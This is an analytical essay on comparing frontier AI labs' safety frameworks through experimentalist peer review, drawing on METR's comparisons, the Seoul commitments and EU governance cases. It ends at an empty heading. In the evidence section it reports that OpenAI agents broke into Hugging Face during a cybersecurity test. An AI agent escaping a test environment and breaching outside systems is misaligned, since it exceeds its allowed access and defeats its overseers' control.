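# Experimentalist peer review for comparing AI labs' safety frameworks

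## Lab safety frameworks and the question of how to compare them

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer sets out how it will identify, assess and limit severe risks from its models. The risks are mostly catastrophic: help with making biological weapons, large cyberattacks, and an AI system that its developer can no longer control. Frontier labs ("labs" for short) write these frameworks. They are the developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each lab drafts its own framework and can rewrite it. Legislators in California, New York and the European Union have since built on these documents, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute.

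One idea for improving the frameworks is experimentalist governance, which comes from political science. Participants who share a goal but do not know the best way to reach it try different approaches, report to one another, and adjust. For this to work among AI labs, someone must first be able to compare what the labs have written.

### What a framework contains

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) divides a complete framework into four parts, following older high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Risk identification is the search for ways a model could cause harm, including ways nobody has listed yet. Risk analysis and evaluation sets how much risk the company will accept and turns that into measurable thresholds. Risk treatment consists of the safeguards, and risk governance sets out who makes decisions and who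 checks them. An if-then rule links the thresholds to the safeguards. If tests show that a model has reached a certain level of danger, the protections must have reached a matching level. If they cannot, the lab pauses development or deployment.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, includes a threshold for chemical and biological weapons of known types. A model crosses this threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them with catastrophic results. For models past the threshold, Anthropic plans to maintain protections that it calls ASL-3. These include classifiers (separate programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers), access controls that exempt trusted users from the screening, bounties for people who find ways around it, and security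 measures against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The policy also recommends that every developer in the industry make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm by using or stealing its model. Anthropic expects to meet that standard for this threshold but does not guarantee it.

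METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) sorts the contents of all twelve published frameworks more finely and lists nine recurring elements.

| Element | What the lab sets out | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Abilities that would pose severe risk and call for new safeguards | 9 of 12 |
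| Model weight security | Protection against theft of the model | 11 |
| Deployment mitigations | Measures against misuse of a model in use | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | When it will hold back a release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | When it will stop building | 8 |
| Full capability elicitation | Testing that does not underestimate the model | 7 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | When tests take place | 9 |
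| Accountability | Internal and external oversight | 12 |
| Updating | How the policy will change | 12 |

METR counted an element as present whether the lab gave it a sentence or several pages, so the table shows which topics each lab covers but doesn't rank the labs. The gaps are still informative. Every lab describes safeguards and promises to update its policy, but a third give no conditions for halting development.

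### From one policy to twelve

METR introduced the concept in 2023, and in September of that year Anthropic became the first company to publish such a policy. Only a few companies had such policies before the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, when the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to a common set of voluntary commitments. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) gave the companies until the next summit, in France, to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks. Each was to name the thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable, explain how it had chosen them, and describe what it would do if a model crossed one. If no safeguard could bring the risk back below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model. The companies could change their approach if they publicly explained why.

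Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to twenty. Twelve of them have published a framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. The index in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not (01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI) and two partial cases. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

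At the time, one commentator thought the commitments were about as good as any short of everyone signing up to a specific policy. But the commentator complained in *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)* that people discussed which companies had a plan and hardly looked at what the existing policies contained or whether the companies followed them.

### Why the frameworks resist comparison

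Labs' safety frameworks are hard to compare, first because they cover different risks. In METR's comparison, Meta's framework covers cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. Google DeepMind's adds nuclear and radiological weapons, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend). Cohere's covers malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code, which reflects a different idea of what a framework is for. A lab may also address a risk outside its framework, so a reader who compares only the frameworks could mistake a missing topic for neglect. When OpenAI revised its framework in 2025, for example, it removed persuasion and said it would address it through usage rules and investigations of misuse.

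Even where labs cover the same risk, they define their thresholds differently and measure against different baselines. For biological weapons, OpenAI's "High" threshold is meaningful help to a novice in creating a known threat, measured against someone with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's first level is extra expected harm "at severe scale" from actors with low to medium resources, measured against a world without generative AI. Microsoft rates a model high-risk if it gives meaningful uplift to someone with a science degree working on a known weapon, or to a PhD-level expert working on a new one. These thresholds may well describe roughly the same model, or they may be a year or more of progress apart, and the wording doesn't show which.

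The labs also often don't explain clearly how they chose these thresholds, although the Seoul commitments called for such an explanation. The Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy organisation that grades AI companies, noted that OpenAI had not included how it defined its thresholds, and that Google DeepMind attributed its own to "ongoing analysis" without giving details.

The frameworks' wording also makes them hard to compare. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to actions as serious as pausing development, and thresholds that depend on words like "severe" with no measurable condition. Several labs define risk relative to what competitors have already released, so the standard can fall for everyone at once. Two labs might also use identical sentences but intend to do quite different things.

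The frameworks also differ in who makes decisions. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal advisory group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership approves or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the process. *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to*, a side-by-side reading of the 2025 versions, reports that at Anthropic the chief executive, a designated safety officer and the board signed off, while at Google DeepMind a governance body had to approve a written safety case before general release. Across the twelve frameworks, Stelling and colleagues often could not tell who held the final decision or a veto.

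The frameworks keep changing. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, so METR's comparison of December 2025 quotes an Anthropic text that no longer applies. Google DeepMind (2025) added a new kind of threshold, the "tracked capability level", to its framework in April 2026. In May OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework, written around legal requirements, alongside its existing Preparedness Framework. Anyone comparing OpenAI with a rival now has to choose between the two documents or read both.

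### The proposal and its rivals

In an experimentalist system for safety frameworks, labs and governments would agree on a few shared goals, such as keeping AI from helping novices build biological weapons. Each lab would pursue those goals by its own methods and report on what it did and how well it worked. People who do the same job at other labs would examine the report and compare it with their own practice. The participants would then revise the goals and the methods based on what they learned.

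The Seoul commitments already contain much of this. They set common outcomes, let each company choose its method, and require public reasons when a company changes its approach. But they do not require labs to review one another's practice. The signatories did promise some outside scrutiny through external red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model), incentives for third parties to find and report flaws, and more detailed information for trusted bodies such as their home governments. However, each company decides whether outsiders assess the framework itself, and has only to explain "how, if at all," they do.

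No author appears to have applied experimentalist governance to frontier labs by name. The closest work, *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025), applies the theory, developed by the political scientists Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin, to jurisdictions. It treats the EU, with its AI Act, as one of several regulators that watch and selectively copy each other. Legal scholars have also used the label for regulatory sandboxes, in which a firm tries out an AI product under a regulator's supervision. Neither application involves labs reviewing one another's safety policies. The model described above therefore combines Sabel and Zeitlin's cycle, the practice of peer review from other fields, and comparisons from groups such as METR, and should not be read as any one author's plan.

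*Who Can Say No?* (2026) takes a closely related approach. It treats frontier AI as polycentric, with several partly independent centres that each have some influence and watch the others. On this view, the first lab to publish its decision rules creates a standard for measuring the rest, and it reveals little to competitors because the rules concern governance, not capabilities. The paper concedes that an agreement among the labs would not bind them.

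Any such scheme has to fit between two positions that Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, describes and rejects (2026). In the first, government enforces existing law and otherwise leaves the industry to regulate itself through voluntary standards. In the second, government restricts frontier models until developers prove them safe.

Uniform binding rules are attractive because they do not depend on goodwill. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) proposes federal standards for frontier developers, with government examiners who test models and inspect safety practices from the outset. It argues that without these measures, safety rests on developers' own promises. Carpenter (2024) examines approval regulation, in which a product needs a regulator's consent before it reaches the market, as medicines do.

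It is hard to know what the rules should require. The experts in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) agreed on little about what a company should do once a model breaches a threshold. Narayanan, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance at the Frontier*, compared five American governance proposals and found no consensus on which techniques reduce risk most effectively. A legislature that fixed one method now would be guessing. This is the experimentalist's strongest argument, but it counts against detailed rules much more than against binding ones. Under the approach in *From Principles to Rules* (2024), for example, the law would require developers to reduce risk to an acceptable level, leave them some choice of method, and have regulators watch closely, perhaps from desks inside the labs. Carpenter expects labs to do much of the monitoring of one another and regulators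 to learn by doing. The main disagreement is therefore over who judges a lab's choices and what happens when the judgement is bad.

Self-regulation without review is fast and leaves decisions to the people who know the models best, but it also produced the documents described above, with their vague wording. Comparison could plausibly improve them. Stelling and colleagues estimate that a lab that copied the best practice of every peer would score three times the current median. But a lab can only copy practices that at least one of its peers already has. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a longtime critic of the labs, argues in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that the leading frameworks fall short of the basic risk assessment expected in mature fields. If that is right, labs that measured themselves only against each other could all pass with inadequate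 frameworks, so part of the standard would have to come from outside the group.

### Three questions for the evidence

People who claim that peer review "works" tend not to distinguish between changing the text of the documents, changing what labs do, and reducing risk.

The documents are the easiest to check, because anyone can compare an old version with a new one. Outside readers have already had a small effect on one of them. After Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, readers pointed out that its threshold for automated AI research could mean a doubling in either the pace of AI progress or researchers' productivity. Anthropic (2026) says that it fixed the wording in April and that the substance hardly changed. In most cases it will be harder to tell whether outside readers caused a change, because labs also revise their frameworks when a law takes effect or a new model surprises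 them.

A lab's compliance with its framework is harder to see than the framework itself. In its log, Anthropic also admitted in October 2024 that it had missed some of its own requirements in the policy's first year. One round of tests finished three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic judged the risk minimal, and the lapses do look minor. The public knows of them because Anthropic checked its own compliance and reported the results, and a comparison of published frameworks would not have revealed them.

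A lab's actions can match its framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September 2026 that Astra was the company's first model to meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework required stronger safeguards for such a model during development and before release. The company released Astra two days later, and its *Safety overview* (2026) describes significantly strengthened protections against harmful cyber activity. These steps followed the framework's if-then rule as written, but we don't know what OpenAI would have done with the same model and no framework.

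The hardest of the three questions is whether any of this lowers the risk. OpenAI had a framework in force in July 2026 when its agents, during a cybersecurity test, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By August the company was rewriting the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The breach shows that a lab can have thresholds, safeguards and a chain of approval and still lose control of a test. It does not show that the framework was useless, since there might have been more breaches without it.

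A further complication is that the danger to society depends on all the developers together. Anthropic gives this as its reason for separating its own plans from its advice to the industry. If a careful lab slows down and a careless one takes the lead, the world may be no safer even though the careful lab's conduct has improved. Because catastrophes are rare, several years without one would be weak evidence about whether review reduces risk. Anyone testing this will have to look at more frequent events, such as break-ins, near misses and safeguards that fail when testers attack them.

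## How experimentalist governance is meant to work

Sabel and Zeitlin (2007), in *Learning from Difference*, developed their theory by studying how the European Union makes rules. National governments in the EU share many broad aims, but their institutions and circumstances differ, so a uniform rule that suits one country may be unworkable in another. According to the paper, the EU had come to deal with this in much the same way in sixteen policy fields, from telecommunications to pensions and fundamental rights. The approach is "experimentalist" because everyone involved treats the current rules as provisional.

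### The four elements

The most compact definition comes from Sabel and Zeitlin (2011), in *Experimentalism in Transnational Governance*. An experimentalist arrangement has four elements:

1. Central and local units, together with outsiders who have a stake in the matter, provisionally set broad goals and the measures for judging progress towards them.
2. The local units have wide discretion to pursue those goals in their own way.
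3. As a condition of this autonomy, the local units must report regularly on their performance and take part in a peer review, which compares their results with those of units using other means to the same ends.
4. The participants periodically revise the goals, the measures and the decision-making procedures in response to the review.

In the EU, the local units are usually national ministries or regulators. In a scheme for AI, they would be the labs, and the centre would be whatever body convened them. The 2007 paper adds that newcomers take part in the revisions once their views come to seem indispensable to a fair discussion.

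Sabel and Zeitlin describe these elements as functions that many different institutions can perform. A group of countries could monitor progress through an agency, a council of regulators, a network of experts, or several of these together. One institution can also perform several functions. A formal peer review may compare methods, give citizens' groups material for holding a government to account, reveal that a country lacks the capacity to do the work, and lead everyone to rethink the goal. So the absence of a "peer review board" among AI labs would not show that the function is missing. One would have to check whether anybody compares the labs' results and whether anything changes afterwards. The drawback of such a loose definition is that it makes it easy to see almost any arrangement as experimentalist.

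### One cycle in European water policy

EU water policy is the standard illustration, and Sabel and Zeitlin (2012) used it again five years later in *Experimentalist Governance*. In 2000, after long negotiations, the EU adopted the Water Framework Directive. It replaced seven detailed directives from the 1970s, covering matters such as dangerous substances and water for fish, with the broad aim that member states achieve "good status" for their waters by 2015. "Good status" covered the ecology of a river as well as its chemistry, but the legislators deliberately left the term open so that the people carrying out the directive could work out how to measure it.

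National governments kept considerable freedom to decide how to reach the goal through their management plans for each river basin. But their results can be compared only if "good" means roughly the same thing everywhere. So in May 2001 the Water Directors, the senior national officials for water policy, set up the Common Implementation Strategy, a forum that the directive did not mention. Its working groups started from what member states already did and drafted technical guidance, including indicators and values for judging water quality. A coordination group chaired by the European Commission, the EU's executive, reviewed the drafts, and the Water Directors met twice a year to steer the process. The guidance was not binding, and the participants expected to keep updating it.

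Member states then had to send the Commission their management plans and monitoring programmes. The Commission surveyed these in progress reports, compared them using scoreboards built on benchmarks the forum had developed, and proposed improvements.

Every two years the participants reviewed the forum itself, and as a result they handed the drafting of guidance to small expert groups. The Commission and the member states could also make guidance legally binding, as they did for national reporting, and expert groups modelled on the forum helped to prepare further directives. *Emerging Experimentalism in EU Environmental Governance* (von Homeyer, 2010) describes a wider shift in EU environmental policy, in which many important decisions moved from the drafting of laws to their implementation.

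This account describes the procedure but gives little information about the condition of the rivers. Sabel and Zeitlin, writing eight years before the deadline, said openly that they were presenting the institutions as designed, because the evidence did not allow a comprehensive assessment of their effects. Behagel and Arts (2013), who studied the directive in the Netherlands, object in *Democratic governance and political rationalities* that frameworks of this kind undervalue politics. Officials who compare river plans may be fighting over who pays as well as solving a shared problem.

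Member states committed to good water status before anyone had settled how to measure it, then built the measure together. AI labs could likewise start without an agreed measure of catastrophic risk. Their task would be harder, though, because nobody can sample catastrophes every month the way a ministry samples river water.

### Why comparison should produce learning

Sabel and Zeitlin justify the cycle by arguing that, in many fields, people discover what works only by trying it, and sometimes discover along the way what problem they are solving. In those fields, even experts could not write the right rule in advance.

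Differences between participants become useful here. When countries manage their rivers differently but face similar problems, each can see alternatives in operation. If they all used the same method and it failed, officials wouldn't know what to try instead. Solutions rarely transfer intact from one country to another, so the main benefit of comparison is that it makes officials question their habits. An official who has always done something one way has to explain why to someone who did it differently and perhaps better. The theory therefore gives consensus a smaller role than most accounts of deliberation do. Participants need enough agreement to act for now, and their remaining disagreements drive the next revision.

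The EU's rules on environmental impact assessment show how a review can change a rule. The original 1985 directive required developers seeking approval for a project to supply information about its environmental effects, but they could largely ignore alternatives. The Commission had to report on implementation every five years, drawing partly on reports from member states, and it came to regard this neglect as a major weakness. The EU then amended the directive to require developers to describe the main alternatives they had studied and give reasons for their choice. Still, a system can get good at revising its rules while practice lags behind. Andrea Lenschow, whom Sabel and Zeitlin quote, called this directive one of the worst implemented pieces of environmental legislation.

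Comparing results also helps little when the results that matter are rare disasters. *Regulation under Uncertainty* (Sabel, Herrigel and Kristensen, 2018) examines this problem in Norway's offshore oil and gas industry, where independent firms can jointly create a hazard that none of them notices. Neither the regulator nor the firms know what needs to be done, so the regulator has to get firms to search their own practices for hazards. Because such searches always miss something, it also has to promote the reporting of incidents that could be precursors to catastrophe. After an incident, firms trace the root cause and correct it, alert others in a similar position, and update the design of the next generation of equipment.

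If the lesson from oil rigs carries over to AI, labs would learn more from comparing incidents than from comparing the wording of thresholds. After the Hugging Face break-in, for example, a reviewer from another lab would want to know how the agents got out, which safeguard failed, and whether the reviewer's own lab had the same weakness. The labs' methods would also have to differ in substance, because if all the labs have copied the same tests, they may all miss the same problem, and comparing them would not reveal it.

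### Answering to peers

In ordinary accountability, a principal, such as a legislature, tells an agent, such as a regulatory agency, what to achieve and later checks whether it did so. This works as long as the principal knows what it wants precisely enough to recognise it. Sabel and Zeitlin argue that in much of modern regulation nobody knows this precisely, so checking against the original instructions would only show whether the agency had followed a guess.

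They build their alternative on work by Phedon Nicolaides and colleagues, who tried to apply the principal-agent model to the EU. In that analysis, national authorities may depart from their instructions for selfish reasons and still reveal an option that the EU had overlooked and prefers. A principal that punished every departure would lose such discoveries. Nicolaides and colleagues would instead leave the authority free to decide, but require it to explain its decisions and show how it had considered the effects on others. The authority would also be open to challenge in court and, preferably, to periodic peer review. Nicolaides and colleagues favor peer review because they think only peers know enough to judge the explanation.

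Sabel and Zeitlin call this dynamic accountability. Participants justify their choices to their peers by comparing them with the alternatives, rather than by showing that they followed a fixed rule. The accountability is "dynamic" because a good justification may lead participants to change the rule.

For example, a regulator that treated OpenAI as its agent would ask whether the company had tested its model against its stated threshold for biological weapons, on time and by the stated method. A reviewer from Google DeepMind would instead ask why OpenAI's baseline is the tools of 2021 rather than a world without generative AI. OpenAI would need a reason that satisfied a reviewer whose company had chosen the other baseline, and Google DeepMind would have to defend its own choice in return.

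Peers may have the knowledge to review one another but lack independence, which *Who Can Say No?* treats as what makes a challenge credible. That paper describes a chain of reliance in which society depends on governments, governments on labs, and boards on executives, and it calls for observable evidence that somebody in the chain has exercised control. Rival labs could be too harsh on one another, or too lenient because they share an interest in avoiding regulation. The claim that only peers know enough is also open to doubt in AI, since METR tests frontier models without building any. The version from Nicolaides and colleagues includes the courts as well as peers, and a purely voluntary scheme among labs would have no equivalent to the courts.

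### What the model is not

Certification audits, league tables and self-regulation all share features with experimentalist governance. A certification auditor checks whether a firm meets a standard, and the firm passes or fails. Forestry is a good test case because certification there became part of an experimentalist process. The Forest Stewardship Council emerged in the early 1990s, after governments had failed to negotiate a forest convention, and it faced rival schemes led by industry. Retailers, government purchasing agencies and industry associations then publicly compared the schemes. Sabel and Zeitlin report that the industry schemes raised their standards and the Council made certification cheaper and more practical, though the two sides still differed on key issues. The process was experimentalist because the schemes were compared and then revised, while the audits of individual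 forests remained ordinary certification.

A league table compares participants without requiring any of them to explain themselves. The Commission's water scoreboards resemble one because they show which member states are behind, which might well embarrass a minister. But they are experimentalist because the member states helped write the benchmarks, report on their own experience, and can get the benchmarks changed if they measure the wrong thing. The Future of Life Institute's grades for AI companies are a league table as long as no lab has to answer for its grade.

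Under ordinary self-regulation, a company sets its own rules and checks itself. Anthropic is a fair test case because it does this relatively openly. It has published its lapses and corrected its wording after readers objected. Its self-regulation therefore includes discretion, reporting and revision, but not peer review, because no other lab has to compare its own practice with Anthropic's and explain the differences. A private scheme could still be experimentalist. In food safety, seven large retailers agreed to treat four private standards as equivalent after an industry initiative had benchmarked them against one another, and Sabel and Zeitlin count such benchmarking as a route to an experimentalist regime.

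### Whether the conditions hold among frontier labs

Sabel and Zeitlin set two conditions for experimentalist governance, which they consider quite minimal. The first is strategic uncertainty, in which policymakers recognise that they do not know how to achieve their declared goals and cannot work it out from a general preference for markets or planning. The second is a polyarchic distribution of power, in which no single actor can impose its preferred solution without taking the others' views into account. Both conditions depend partly on how the actors perceive their situation. They matter because an actor who already knew the answer or could impose one would have little reason to listen to the others.

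Frontier AI involves much uncertainty. Carpenter suggests that this may be Knightian uncertainty, in which people cannot put reliable probabilities on what might happen, and that imagining scenarios would then matter at least as much as estimating their likelihood. According to Crum, fundamental uncertainty separates AI from earlier digital technologies. Regulators of online privacy could build on policies that existed before the internet, but some of the dangers of AI have no such precedent. Rules may also become outdated quickly. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a 2026 commentary, warns that a federal safety standard could become irrelevant within months. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026) argues that legal uncertainty of this kind has some benefit, within reasonable bounds, because it lets people work out what abstract requirements mean in practice.

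The uncertainty is greater in some areas than in others, though. Nobody has a dependable way to show that a very capable model is not pursuing aims of its own, so labs could learn a lot from comparing their attempts. Protecting model weights from theft is closer to ordinary computer security, and where good practice is known, a minimum requirement would be simpler than a cycle of review. Labs may also disagree about how much risk of catastrophe is acceptable, which comparing methods will not settle. And since policymakers have to recognise their own uncertainty, a lab convinced that it already has the right approach would not meet the condition, whatever outsiders thought.

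The condition about power holds among the labs themselves, since no lab can dictate another's safety policy. Their small number is a separate problem. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) counts roughly five and suggests that, at this scale, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private system of assessors built from scratch. Five labs offer few methods to compare, and reviewers would always know whose work they were criticising. Sabel and Zeitlin warn that one powerful player may be able to veto solutions even where it cannot impose its own, and in a group of five a single refusal would leave a large gap. The group would also soon become incomplete, because *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) predicts that capabilities will spread quickly to smaller developers whose practices governments can hardly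 observe.

Governments are more likely to impose a solution, and the EU has partly done so. Its AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's turnover, and the OECD's *EU General-Purpose AI (GPAI) Code of Practice* (2026) describes how the accompanying code turns the Act's obligations into specific measures on risk assessment, safety testing and incident reporting. But the EU's AI Office led the drafting of that code with many outside participants. Crum reads this arrangement as a recognition that regulators may struggle to keep up without the firms' expertise, and expects fines only after a long exchange between regulator and company.

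ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes US federal minimum standards that would draw on industry practice, government analysis and independent research, and could never be lowered. This partly conflicts with the idea that every rule is provisional, because a requirement that turned out to be useless might be hard to remove. But the two could coexist, because a federal regulator would impose only the minimum, and labs could still try different methods above it and compare them.

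*EU Regulation Between Uniformity, Differentiation, and Experimentalism* (Zeitlin and Rangoni 2022) compares electricity with banking and considers a further condition, interdependence, alongside uncertainty. Labs are interdependent in at least one sense, because a disaster at one would probably bring public anger and tighter regulation on all.

### The 2012 exchange

The journal *Regulation & Governance* published a symposium on the theory in 2012. In *Experimentalist governance*, Eckert and Börzel (2012) introduced the symposium as a critical engagement with a book on the EU that Sabel and Zeitlin edited in 2010. Sabel and Zeitlin replied to their critics, and they had already answered several of the objections in their 2007 paper.

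In *Experimentalist governance in the EU: The emperor's new clothes?*, Börzel (2012) asked how the concept differed from existing ones, how common the practice was compared with other forms of governance, how it affected policy, and whether it solved or worsened the EU's democratic deficit.

Her challenge to the concept's distinctiveness only partly succeeds. Political scientists already had terms for networks of officials, for non-binding "soft law", and for bargaining under the threat of legislation. Sabel and Zeitlin answer that none of these captures a system in which participants keep rewriting the rules by comparing their experience. That seems right, since a network can run for decades without revising anything. But they also treat sanctions as incidental and allow almost any institution to perform each function, so the concept risks fitting everything. *New Governance fatigue?* similarly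 criticizes theories of multilevel and network governance as too comprehensive, although it then uses experimentalism as a basis for further research. Anyone who applies the idea to labs should say beforehand what would not count. For example, the scheme would fail the definition if several rounds of review passed and no lab changed its framework or its practice.

Börzel's question about effects is a more serious objection. The 2007 paper shows that similar designs appeared in many policy fields, but not that they led to better policy than ordinary legislation would have. It is also unsettled when people choose to govern this way. ECPR's *Author-meets-Critics* (2024), a conference panel on a book by Rangoni, still listed this question twelve years after the symposium.

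Fossum (2012), in *Reflections on experimentalist governance*, found experimentalist governance a useful heuristic for understanding complex and diverse political systems. He also examined its micro-foundations, the assumptions about why individual participants would behave as the theory requires. An official has no obvious reason to admit a failure to foreign colleagues, or to drop a familiar method because theirs worked better. Sabel and Zeitlin rely heavily on argument to bring about this behavior, but they concede that without some outside discipline participants may cooperate only superficially or manipulate their information to look good. Their remedy is to make the alternative to cooperation sufficiently unattractive.

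This problem is worse for labs than for ministries. A lab that reports a failed safeguard may lose sales, attract lawsuits and help a competitor, whereas a water ministry that reports a polluted river loses no customers. Delaying a model is also costly because labs recover a significant part of its training cost in the few months after release, according to Hyperdimensional. There is little reason to expect labs to be candid unless a scheme protects or rewards candour.

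Verdun (2012), in *Experimentalist governance in the European Union*, is more sympathetic. She sees the model as useful where EU institutions lack clear powers and member states will not accept a single policy, because it may achieve goals that the EU's usual law-making would not. This fairly answers critics who compare experimentalism with an ideal law that nobody can pass. It also limits the claim, because experimentalism has to do better than any workable rule that legislators can agree on and enforce.

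All three critics raised the question of democracy. Fossum argued that judging the model's contribution properly requires more attention to elected representation, and Verdun closed by asking what challenges the model poses to democratic processes. Sabel and Zeitlin had claimed only that when governments must publicly justify their choices beside those of other governments, citizens and political parties get better material for contesting them, not that this would automatically produce democracy. The claim depends on publicity, and labs that reviewed one another in private would give the public nothing to argue with. Unlike the officials who compare river plans, lab employees do not work for elected governments, and the people who would bear most of the risk have no vote in the company.

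## What the EU's Open Method of Coordination achieved

Since 1997 the European Union has used comparison and persuasion to coordinate national policies in fields where governments would not let it legislate. Under the Open Method of Coordination (OMC), governments agree on common objectives, measure progress with shared indicators, report on what they have done, and discuss one another's policies. A government that changes nothing cannot be fined. Scholars have long argued about whether the method has any effect. Their studies matter for AI labs because they show what happens when participants write their own reports and can ignore the response.

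### From employment policy to a general method

The method began with jobs. The Amsterdam Treaty of 1997 added a chapter on employment to EU law, and in November of that year EU leaders agreed on the first guidelines of the European Employment Strategy. According to Sabato (2012), in *The Peer-Review Meetings in the European Employment Strategy*, there were nineteen of them, under four headings: employability, entrepreneurship, the adaptability of firms and workers, and equal opportunities. The treaty laid down a yearly cycle:

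1. The Council, where national ministers meet, adopts guidelines.
2. Each government reports on its employment policies in a national plan.
3. The Commission and the Council examine the plans together and publish a joint report that compares the countries.
4. The Council may address recommendations to individual countries, on a proposal from the Commission.

In March 2000, at a summit in Lisbon, EU leaders gave the approach its name and extended it to other fields. No treaty defines the OMC, so Lelie and Vanhercke (2013), in *Inside the Social OMC's Learning Tools*, define it using the summit's conclusions, which list guidelines with timetables, indicators and benchmarks, national and regional targets, and periodic monitoring and peer review "organised as mutual learning processes". The leaders wanted to spread good practice and bring countries closer to the EU's main goals. They also set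 2010 employment targets of 70% for people of working age and 60% for women, and a further summit in 2001 added a target of 50% for older workers.

The OMC eventually covered more than ten policy fields. The best-studied, apart from employment, is the Social OMC, which deals with poverty, pensions, and health and long-term care. The treaty gave the EU no power to issue recommendations to individual countries in these areas, so the Commission listed "challenges" for each country in its joint reports with the Council. Some challenges were quite pointed. Germany's in the 2005 report included ensuring that its Hartz IV benefit reform did not push more people into poverty, and Luxembourg's in later reports included limiting the overuse of antibiotics.

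### A peer review meeting

Peer review meetings became part of the Employment Strategy in 1999. Sabato uses official documents and six interviews with people involved to describe how the meetings worked after a reorganisation in 2005. There were six meetings a year, each lasting a day and a half. A government that wanted to host one wrote a page or two about a policy it considered successful, preferably with evaluation data. The Commission's employment department chose among the proposals, and up to twelve other countries then signed up as reviewers.

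Most of the examination was done in writing. An independent expert from the host country wrote up to fifteen pages on how the policy worked, what problems it had faced and whether it might work elsewhere. Experts from the visiting countries replied with up to five pages each. At the meeting, the host's expert and officials presented the policy, and the visitors then went to see it in operation, perhaps at a job centre or a firm. They questioned the people who ran it, split into smaller groups, and then discussed what they could use at home. Government officials, the independent experts, Commission staff and consultants attended, but no politicians did.

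The consultants sent round a short summary a week later and a full one within four weeks. The Commission encouraged the officials to pass the results on to their colleagues. A brief report also went to the committee of national officials that prepared the Council's work on employment, but the procedure required no further action from anyone.

Participation was voluntary, and governments were often reluctant to take part, especially as hosts. Some thought they had no good practice to offer, while others did not want anyone reviewing their policies. Commission officials told Sabato about long campaigns of "gentle persuasion". A host might want advice on a new measure or just want to advertise it, and visiting countries sometimes came as a favour, to fill the room. One government representative said participants tried to be "urbane and polite". They might dispute details in the experts' papers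 but never the overall findings.

The Social OMC had two kinds of peer review. One took place in Brussels among the national officials on the Social Protection Committee. In the early years, fifty or sixty people listened to presentations of every country's complete anti-poverty plan, with almost no time for discussion. By 2008 the committee had split into working groups. Each country had fifteen minutes to present, two others had five minutes each to assess it, and then there were five minutes for replies and fifteen for general comments. The total of 45 minutes was still short for reviewing a national pension strategy, but it was an improvement on the earlier format.

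The other kind took place in the host country over two days, usually with seven or eight visiting countries and representatives of two European networks of charities or other interested groups. The host government could present a failing policy and ask for help before reforming it. This is closer to what experimentalists have in mind than a showcase is, because the host starts by admitting a problem.

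### Changes in vocabulary and procedure

Governments adopted the method's language more readily than anything else. Sabato summarises the findings of *The Open Method of Co-ordination in Action*, an early collection of country and thematic studies edited by Zeitlin and Philippe Pochet (2005), and of a 2009 successor. The emphasis of national debates shifted from reducing unemployment to raising the share of people in work, and from helping people after they lost their jobs to preventing long-term unemployment. Terms such as "flexicurity", which means combining flexible employment with security for workers, entered domestic politics. In some countries this put new issues on the agenda.

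Zeitlin also found that ministries with overlapping responsibilities coordinated better, as did central and regional governments, and that more groups outside government took part in policymaking. Sabato reports a wide consensus in the literature on procedural effects of this kind. Zeitlin is one of the inventors of experimentalist theory, so it helps that other researchers reached similar conclusions in a different way.

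The most detailed of these later studies, *Analysis and Follow-up of Mutual Learning in the Context of Peer Review* (2012), covers the Social OMC's meetings in host countries. The Public Policy and Management Institute and the European Social Observatory carried it out for the Commission. They mapped 58 peer reviews held between 2004 and 2010, studied ten of them closely, including some apparent failures, and conducted 171 interviews. They traced what happened in both the host countries and selected visiting countries.

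The clearest result was a "mirror effect", in which officials who had to explain their own policy to foreigners sometimes changed their minds about it. Several hosts meant to show off a success and discovered that it was less successful than they had thought. Site visits often prompted the awkward questions, and charities and other stakeholders were often the first to raise critical points. Interviewees also said that the pressure felt harder than they had expected. This supports the theory's claim that comparison unsettles habits, at least for the people who took part.

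The effect did not spread far beyond the participants. They usually told their colleagues about the meeting in person, and the researchers found no formal channel in any country for passing on the lessons. The host, the Commission and the organisers did not follow up the review in any of the ten cases. Officials often changed jobs, and the knowledge could easily leave with them.

### Changes in policy

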